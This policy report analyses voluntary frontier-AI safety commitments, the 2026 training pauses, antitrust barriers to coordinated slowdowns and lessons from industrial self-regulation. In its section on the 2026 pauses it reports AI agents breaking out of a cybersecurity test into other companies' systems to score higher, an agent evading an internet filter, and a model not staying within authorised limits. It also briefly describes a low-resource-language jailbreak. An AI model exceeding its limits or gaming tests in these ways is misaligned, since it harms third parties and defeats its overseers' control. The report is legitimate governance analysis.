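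The practices that spread were fairly easy to adopt. Publishing a framework requires little of a developer, and a classifier lets it keep selling the model. A developer that promises to stop training could lose its lead. Eight of METR's twelve frameworks included conditions for halting development, but that count includes the version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Williams and Freund worried about the example Anthropic had set because competitors can copy a retreat from a commitment as easily as they can copy a safeguard.

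### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face and Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they were trying to score higher on the test. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training.

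OpenAI had already restricted another model that summer. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) described a model that could work on a problem for a long time. During limited use by staff, the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, then used the failures to design new tests and to monitor the model's whole course of action.

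OpenAI announced a two-week training pause on 18 August, the first time it had paused any AI development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made the work more urgent. The pause was narrow, and eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* stresses that it was not a development freeze. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work.

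Anthropic's restraint also followed accidents, in which its models attacked three organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks).

OpenAI stopped work again in late September, saying it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would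 resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which it judges for itself. In November it named METR to study misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run. That may mean large-scale training had resumed, but METR could also study the records of an earlier run.

A few days after the second pause, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

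Most of these pauses followed an accident or an unexpected failure rather than a model crossing a published threshold, which suggests that the commitments did not cause most of them. The clearest exception is the extra security for GPT-6 Astra in August, which followed evidence that the model might have crossed the Critical threshold. OpenAI's framework may still have helped in other cases by giving the company staff and procedures for judging safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell unless OpenAI publishes its internal discussions.

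Self-interest explains much of the restraint. An agent that breaks into another company's systems exposes its developer to lawsuits, and one that ignores its limits is a poor product. In the two-developer game, going fast had become costly even for the winner. Self-interest gives little reason to expect similar restraint over a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because most of the harm would fall on people who aren't the developer's customers.

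The pauses were also too short to test how far a developer would let itself fall behind its competitors. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra sixteen days after announcing the August pause. OpenAI's decision to shelve Astra's successor is better evidence of restraint, because Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the same week. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it might have acted differently if it had been behind.

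Outsiders also learn mainly about the restraint that companies choose to announce. According to Fortune, it emerged in early September that OpenAI had not disclosed another incident, in which a different group of its agents took control of a page on a German wiki.

### Proposals to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had published a report arguing that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic also said, as quoted in the legal publication Lawfare, that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same "in a verifiable manner".

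Such offers put no pressure on any developer to pause first. The Future of Life Institute found that the calls for restraint from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive all depended on several companies in several countries stopping at once, on identical and verifiable terms. None defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A developer that fears losing the lead is sensible to set conditions, but without those details nobody can tell when its offer applies.

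On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The statement did not ask for an immediate slowdown, which probably made it easier for senior executives to support. Some signatories went further. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming growth in AI's abilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival required coordination.

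In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Such slowdowns would not require a developer to get its rivals' agreement first.

Amodei's essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, wrote that "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a general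 slowdown and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns.

The chief executives supported the essay but didn't agree on a pace. Altman's specific promise was about evaluators, whom a company can admit without slowing down. The Joint Commitment that six companies signed on 29 September doesn't limit speed either. President Trump, who also signed it, vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. A few days earlier, he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

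Some opponents suspect that proposals of this kind serve the companies that make them, because leading developers can afford rules that would keep smaller competitors out. Amodei had answered this in August, in a dispute with Silicon Valley investors that Fortune (2026) described. He said that Anthropic tried hard to make proposals that slowed frontier companies, and that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". The effect of a common pace would also depend on its terms. A limit that covered only the largest training runs would exempt most small companies, but a freeze on all new models would protect whichever developer was ahead.

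### Why competitors can't simply agree on a pace

American competition law makes a private agreement between developers risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se", without considering their benefits. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A joint pause in training or releases could look like an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

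A safety motive might not protect an agreement between AI developers from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the law doesn't let competitors argue that competition itself is unreasonable. AI developers could try to distinguish their case by showing that they were preventing a specific danger to the public. But they would be taking a considerable risk, since private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses even if the government approves of the agreement.

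Even a public offer to slow down if others do could raise antitrust concerns. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for using a conference call with analysts to invite its main rival to end a price war. Anthropic's offer concerns safety rather than prices, so the FTC might well see it differently. A company's lawyers would still prefer a clear answer on whether such talks are legal before its executives discussed dates and conditions with a competitor.

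*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a 2025 paper, reports that AI companies are concerned about antitrust law and quotes Anthropic's request for guidance on what safety coordination the law allows. In an article for Lawfare, a legal scholar proposed that the Justice Department and the FTC announce that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Congress could also create safe harbours, legal protections for companies that meet set conditions. Guidance on research would make it easier to share tests and warnings, but an agreement to stop training would need more explicit protection.

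Each developer can still decide independently to pause, and competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, as the employees did when they asked for help with pacing. A joint request is the legally safest route to a common pace, but the president's refusal makes it unlikely to succeed for now. Developers might find it easier to defend a common safety standard, because courts generally judge industry standards under the rule of reason. The standard could specify which tests a model must pass before release. The time spent testing would slow every signatory somewhat, although a rival or customer could still claim that delay was the standard's real purpose.

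## What do voluntary programmes in other industries show?

AI developers' commitments are only three years old, but other industries have run voluntary safety programmes for decades, long enough for researchers to measure some of the results. American chemical companies policed themselves, at first without outside inspectors. Factories had to pass an audit to get the ISO 14001 environmental certificate. Nuclear power companies inspected one another, backed by a regulator, and clothing brands in Bangladesh signed a contract that trade unions could enforce.

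### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. The industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

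Members had to keep reducing waste, but each set its own target, and a company could meet the requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the results to the association. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never expelled anyone for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether self-regulation worked in the chemical industry. They used data on the toxic emissions that 3,606 chemical plants from about 1,500 companies reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size making similar products.

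Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler of two statistical models, they improved more slowly. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared plants or companies with themselves over time, but this second test had little data because few companies joined or left in those years. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report a large reduction that it would have made anyway.

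Because companies chose whether to join, such comparisons can mislead in either direction. Companies that found it hard to cut pollution might have joined for advice, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. Others might have joined to get credit for cuts they had already planned. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, if officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join, but the pressure doesn't directly change pollution at its plant in Louisiana.

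Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress. Their method assumes that a company such as Dow doesn't transfer cleaner technology between its plants. In an earlier draft with a smaller sample, they found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and increases of 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

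The chemical industry's voluntary programme could have made pollution worse by shielding members from government scrutiny. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members received fewer planned government inspections than other companies, and possibly more lenient ones. The industry's reputation also benefited. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that an accident at one chemical company did more damage to the others after a major crisis, but that this effect shrank once the industry had a self-regulatory body.

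The programme did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different method gave only 0.66, which would still be a useful improvement. Members had more reason of their own to follow the safety advice, because an explosion can wreck a company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people.

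From 2005, members also had to pass an outside audit and renew their certificate every three years. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 member and non-member plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Self-selection is less of a problem here than in most studies of auditing, because the association required audits of all its members instead of letting them volunteer.

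One likely reason for the failure is that auditors certified companies for having a system to set and review their goals, without requiring a set level of emissions. The programme also had less left to improve. In a draft of their paper, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite an estimate that laws covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

Members were poor at disclosure too. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that a campaign group phoned 192 member facilities in 1992 with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, two years after the association had introduced reviews by other companies, only 25% of facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

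### ISO 14001: a reputation that members share

The International Organization for Standardization, which sets technical standards for trade, launched ISO 14001 in 1996. To meet this environmental standard, a facility has to review its environmental practices, make someone responsible for them and plan how to correct problems. The facility can declare for itself that it meets the standard, but the organization strongly encourages an outside audit and certificate.

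*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) explains why a company would pay for certification when it could make the same improvements alone. It treats certified companies as what economists call a club, whose members share a benefit, in this case a good reputation, without using it up and can keep it from outsiders. One factory's certificate doesn't make another's less useful, unless every factory has one and it no longer distinguishes any of them. A factory without a certificate can't claim the credit. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility, so joining makes sense only if regulators, customers or neighbours think well of the certificate.

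Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities, of which 151 had a certificate by December 2001. On average, a facility spent 11.4% of 2000 and 2001 in breach of air pollution law, or nearly three months out of 24. Certification reduced this by an estimated 7.7 percentage points, or a little under two months. The estimate is imprecise because so few facilities were certified, and its margin of error runs from about 1 to 14 points.

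The researchers allowed for each facility's earlier record and separately modelled the decision to join. This is a serious attempt to deal with selection, but managers who wanted a certificate may also have been more careful in ways the data didn't capture. Responsible Care gives some reason to suspect this, because its audits followed the ISO 14001 model and had no measurable effect when the association made them compulsory. The difference could also come from what the researchers measured, since a factory can break the law less often while emitting as much as before.

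### Nuclear power: one accident could close every plant

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Later that year, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes the transformation in safety that followed as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to how even the best-run company depended on the staff of the worst, because another bad accident could have turned the public and the government against nuclear power altogether.

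About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people at work, looks for weaknesses and grades the plant. The reports are confidential, but the companies' chief executives learn how their plants compare, so a bad grade embarrasses an executive in front of the other chief executives, who are best able to understand it.

Insurance gives nuclear companies a financial reason to care about the safety of each other's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, and the amount is now well over $100 million per reactor. Devanney, an opinionated blogger on nuclear power, argues that this made the plants each other's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure.

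The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs this system with its power to close a plant. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. The two bodies still work together, and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) for an international review of nuclear safety.

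The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO could depend on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but little had changed. In 1987 the commission shut it down after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room. INPO then told the company's board that its management was unlikely to improve, and the two top executives left.

Unplanned emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. It's hard to say how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) contributed, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every nuclear operator joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members for comparison. Inspections by both INPO and the commission also missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had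 eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining.

### Garment factories: a promise that unions could enforce

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Private auditors had visited factories in the building, but they were checking working conditions, not structural safety. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. No law required brands to sign, but the contract bound those that did. More than 200 brands eventually joined.

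Independent engineers inspected over 1,600 factories and published their findings. Each brand had to help its suppliers afford repairs and stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. If a brand didn't, the unions could take it to arbitration. They brought two cases in 2016, and both brands settled, one for $2.3 million, most of which paid for repairs.

The inspectors found more than 100,000 hazards, including missing fire doors, unsafe wiring and overloaded columns. By the Accord's own count, factories had repaired about 85% of the problems found in the initial inspections by 2018, when the first agreement ended. Many repairs took far longer than planned.

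A rival programme makes it harder to credit the binding contract. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which the unions didn't sign and couldn't enforce in the same way. It reported in 2018 that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. Both programmes used outside engineers and cut off factories that refused to cooperate, so these features may have mattered more than arbitration. Both also began under intense public pressure and counted their own repairs. Their factories supplied well-known foreign brands and could probably afford more than the small subcontractors that neither programme covered.

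### What the more successful programmes had in common

| Programme | Who checked members | Cost of a breach | Evidence of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care until 2005 | The members themselves, with peer review from 1996 | Expulsion in theory, never used | None on pollution; fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditors | The same | No measurable effect from the audits |
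| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | Loss of the certificate | Better compliance with air pollution law |
| INPO | Staff from INPO and other plants | Embarrassment, insurance problems, possible closure by the regulator | Far fewer emergency shutdowns, but no comparison group |
| Bangladesh Accord | Independent engineers | Lost orders for factories; arbitration for brands | About 85% of original hazards repaired by 2018 |

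King and Lenox suggested in 2000 that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* lists similar conditions: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks, and a forum for revising the rules. The audits that Responsible Care later introduced tested only part of this advice, because outsiders now checked the members but a company with a poor record still had little to lose.

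Fear of sharing the blame isn't enough either. Chemical companies had a shared reputation to protect after Bhopal, but King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect that reputation by changing public opinion without changing what its members do. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each company to leave the effort to the others. Nuclear companies had a similar problem, but INPO could identify the weak plants, and insurers and the commission could penalise them.

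A regulator may not be essential if somebody else can impose a serious penalty. In Bangladesh, where the state had enforced building rules poorly, the brands did this by withdrawing their orders. Public reporting may not be essential either, since INPO kept its reports confidential, but the people who read them could act on them. Under the US Joint Commitment, a confidential audit of an AI developer goes to a committee of the developer's own board.

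It is reasonable to infer these conditions from the four cases, but the programmes differed in many ways, and companies were not assigned to them at random.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Frontier AI looks most like nuclear power, because its few developers could inspect each other and a disaster at one could hurt them all. But an AI developer can also gain from a rival's accident if customers switch to its models. American nuclear companies gained much less from a competitor's troubles because they mostly sold electricity in their own regions at regulated prices, so they could share advice more freely.

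Developers also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act. If six of them had to split the cost of any accident equally, a $12 billion accident would cost each of them $2 billion, so each would have a strong reason to inspect the others. But the developer at fault would also pay only $2 billion, when it might otherwise have paid the full $12 billion, so it would have less reason to be careful. The group could charge riskier developers more, but only if its members agreed on how to measure risk.

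An engineer can work out whether a column will support a floor, but AI evaluators have no agreed way to score even a well-known test, as METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Without a better measure, AI auditors may end up checking that a developer has the right procedures, as Responsible Care's auditors did. To show that the chemical programme wasn't working, King and Lenox needed the emissions reports that US law required from plants, whether or not they were members. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no public register of that kind, so a failing programme could look successful for years.

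AI also changes too quickly for the inspection schedules that other industries use. INPO's teams return after two years, and by then an AI developer would have replaced most of its models. Evaluators who work inside a company, as METR's do at Anthropic, are better suited to this pace.

AI developers also have more to gain from cutting corners than factories did. A factory that skipped its environmental audit saved perhaps $100,000 and couldn't take over its market by doing so. A delay that lost Anthropic 1% of its sales in the third quarter of 2026 would have cost it about $168 million. A developer may therefore be unwilling to postpone a model to protect its reputation, even if a factory would pay for an audit for that reason.

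Large businesses that buy access to AI models could try to copy the Bangladesh Accord by signing a contract with each other to stop buying from any developer that an independent body found in serious breach of its safety framework. The developers wouldn't have to sign, just as the factories didn't sign the Accord. But a clothing brand can choose from hundreds of factories, while a company that has built its software around one developer's model may have only a few alternatives. It would need time to switch, and might be reluctant to join an agreement that could force it to.

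## Do the commitments cover developers around the world?

A global standard would have to cover the leading developers in every country and hold each of them to the same terms. The existing commitments on frontier AI do neither completely. None has a membership like that of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every American nuclear operator joined, so that no operator could undercut the others by staying outside.

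### Who has signed what

The table covers seventeen developers in the United States, China, Europe, the Gulf and South Korea. The EU code of practice is a voluntary document that companies can use to comply with the EU's AI law. Its column uses the European Commission's list of signatories from August 2025, so it may omit companies that signed later. The Paris Call column combines the two lists from November 2026.

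| Developer | Seoul commitments | EU code | US Joint Commitment | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | | |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| **China** | | | | |
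| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | No | No | No |
| MiniMax | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |
| Moonshot | No | No | No | No |
| **Europe** | | | | |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Gulf** | | | | |
| G42 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Yes | No | No | No |
| **South Korea** | | | | |
| Naver | Yes | No | No | No |
| Samsung | Yes | No | No | No |

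Fourteen of the seventeen developers in the table have signed the Seoul commitments, more than have signed any of the other three texts. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all four. Mistral is the only developer in the table from outside the United States to have signed anything besides the Seoul commitments.

Counting signatures overstates the commitments' global reach. All seven American companies in the table have published a safety framework, but METR lists frameworks from only two of the seven Seoul signatories based outside the United States, G42 and Naver. Mistral has signed three of the four texts but ranked last among the nine developers the Future of Life Institute graded in 2026. The institute called this "European dissonance" because the European Union leads in regulating AI safety.

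### What Chinese companies promised each other

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed their own text, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. An industry alliance guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the effort, and a think tank under the same ministry announced it. Zhipu, the only Chinese company that had signed at the Seoul summit itself, also signed this text.

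Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the two sets of commitments for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He found some identical wording and concluded that the Seoul commitments had probably inspired the Chinese text directly. The table lists the main points of his comparison beside the Seoul clauses.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
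|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess severe risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Red-team models to find severe threats |
| Thresholds | Set levels at which a risk would be intolerable | No comparable focus on red lines |
| What happens at a threshold | Apply safeguards; if none is enough, don't develop or deploy | No comparable focus on planned responses |
| Security | Protect the weights of unreleased models | Broader requirements for data and critical infrastructure |
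| Open-source models | No separate clause | A specific line on appropriate safety measures |
| Transparency | Publish a framework and explain how outsiders take part | Give information on models' capabilities and limitations |
| Organisation | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Build structures that promote security |

The two texts agree on much of the ordinary safety work but differ on the most demanding part. Chinese signatories have to look for severe threats, but they haven't promised to decide in advance which results would make them stop. Singer suggests that the Chinese government wanted AI to boost the economy, and that red lines might have looked too restrictive while officials were still worried about the effects of a crackdown on technology companies.

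The Chinese text is more relevant to open-source models than the Seoul text. It specifically addresses open-source releases, which are a particular strength of Chinese developers and which the Seoul text covers only under its general rules.

The ministry's involvement may also give the Chinese promises more weight at home than their voluntary form suggests. Singer notes that Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities closely, and that an earlier pledge from the same alliance came before regulation. A company that ignored the ministry's wishes would take a risk that has no clear equivalent for a Seoul signatory. But this pressure would push companies toward the ministry's top priorities, which may not be the risks that worry developers elsewhere.

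### What Chinese developers have published since

In January 2025, Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit the next month and publish frameworks. Two more, MiniMax and 01.AI, were listed as signatories by December 2025, but DeepSeek and Alibaba weren't.

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had no safety framework in June 2026, but the Future of Life Institute found that they had done other safety work. Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to act against their users' or developers' intentions. Z.ai had procedures for responding to incidents and some protection against the risks of using its models in-house. DeepSeek had published safety tests of its R1 model, including results for jailbreaks, in a *Nature* paper in September 2025.

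Outsiders can learn something about particular models from these disclosures, but not what the companies will do about the next one. The institute's reviewers called the companies' reliance on official guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. That is a little harsh, since Chinese developers have to satisfy binding rules before offering a chatbot to the public. But those rules mostly concern what a chatbot tells its users, and they don't replace a plan for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

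In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework with "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings. It is close in structure to the frameworks that signatories of the Seoul commitments agreed to publish. The leading Chinese companies could adopt it without signing anything drafted in the West.

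### China's official position

The Chinese government supports testing for AI risks. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for testing and assessment systems based on risk levels. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 also calls for risk assessment, sharing threat information and wider agreement on safety practices, with the United Nations as the main channel for international cooperation.

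The 2023 initiative also opposes exclusive groups and ideological dividing lines that keep other countries from developing AI. On this view, a standard that a few Western governments and companies write before inviting others to join starts at a serious disadvantage. DeepSeek, for example, seems very unlikely to sign a joint commitment with the president of the United States, regardless of its terms on audits.

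China is building an alternative. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will tentatively be headquartered in Shanghai. The same month, the think tank that had announced the Chinese companies' commitments invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests and resources for evaluating models.

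Common tests would be useful even if they were developed in Shanghai. Without them, developers risk ending up with two sets of tests and no way to convert results from one to the other. American buyers and Chinese officials might distrust scores from each other's countries, even though both countries' texts describe much the same kind of work.

Governments also want different things from international cooperation than most other groups do. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries to develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. A standard that only sets rules for models developed elsewhere may attract little interest in poorer countries.

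### Common questions, but different answers

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments can have different obligations even though they signed the same text. The EU code standardises obligations more, because its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. But no Chinese, Gulf or Korean developer in the table was on the Commission's 2025 list of signatories.

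With the Hiroshima code of October 2023, the G7 tried to set common commitments for a wider group of developers. The code's eleven actions include assessing risks, reporting publicly, sharing information about incidents and investing in security. It doesn't specify how much testing is enough or when a developer should stop.

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework based on the code. A company answers questions in seven areas, from how it identifies risks to how it labels AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers online. Twenty organisations took part in the first round that April, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as NEC, NTT and SoftBank. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers did not take part.

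Readers can compare two companies' answers to the same question side by side, which is easier than searching through documents with different structures. But the questions are mostly open-ended. Two companies might both answer that outside experts red-team their models, even if one gave three specialists a week with a restricted version and the other gave thirty people two months with a version that never refuses. Their answers would match unless both companies volunteered the details.

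Readers could compare companies' answers to a question such as "How many days did outside testers have before release?" They could also compare results if companies had to report them on the same test with the same settings. Even precise answers would need an outside check, because the OECD doesn't verify whether the companies have done what they describe.

Political support for the process also looks weak. The framework got an update in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 leaders didn't mention the Hiroshima process in their June summit texts. The leaders had invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, so the summit was a convenient moment to ask the companies that hadn't filed to do so.

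### The New Delhi summit

The summit that India hosted in February 2026 focused even less on severe risk. American and Indian developers there voluntarily committed to share anonymous, aggregated information about how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and skills. They also committed to improve tests of how well models work in different languages and cultures.

Neither commitment includes setting a threshold or holding back a model. Testing in more languages could still help prevent misuse. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into less widely used languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by trying several languages for each request. A developer that tests refusals only in English can miss this weakness. The New Delhi commitment would be more useful for safety if developers applied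 it to refusals as well as to the quality of ordinary answers.

Each summit has therefore added commitments without requiring companies to meet the earlier ones. A developer could join the New Delhi effort and still have no safety framework a year after the Seoul deadline.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 again addressed severe risk. President Macron brought together about fifty participants, in person and by video. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color summarised the French presidency's account of what they agreed.

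- **Independent evaluation.** Developers will make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models. Governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for evaluation and risk management, using the work of an existing international network on AI measurement. The tests will pay particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.
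- **A public store of results.** Signatories will publish non-sensitive findings in standard formats and collect them in one place that anyone can consult.
- **Incident warnings.** They will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, including possible losses of control, and consider a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan secure channels for whistleblowers.
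- **Means of shutdown.** Developers will put mechanisms in place to interrupt the operation of their models.

This is a clear improvement in independent evaluation over the Seoul commitments, which let a company comply by explaining that it involved no outsiders. The public store could also fix the main weakness of the OECD's reports, if "standard formats" comes to mean the same tests under the same conditions. A developer might still keep an embarrassing result out of the store by calling it sensitive, unless someone else decides what counts as sensitive.

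The participants may differ in how much uniformity they want. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange between countries on assessing risk but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reproduces the Canadian list of signatories: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Support is less broad than the number of signatories suggests, because several of the ten companies don't compete to build the most capable general-purpose models. Synthesia, for example, makes videos with artificial presenters, and Hugging Face is best known for hosting other developers' models.

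NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) quotes Macron as saying that he had secured commitments "from everyone". That can't include the American government, which didn't sign, although ABC Color reported that its treasury secretary took part. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, noted that China, Google and Meta were also missing.

The absence of Google and Meta matters as much for the commitments' common content as for their reach. Both had signed the US Joint Commitment six weeks earlier, so they have agreed to outside checks whose results they can keep private, but not to put findings in a public store. Even if the store worked perfectly, a customer comparing Google's Gemini with Anthropic's Claude would find only Claude there.

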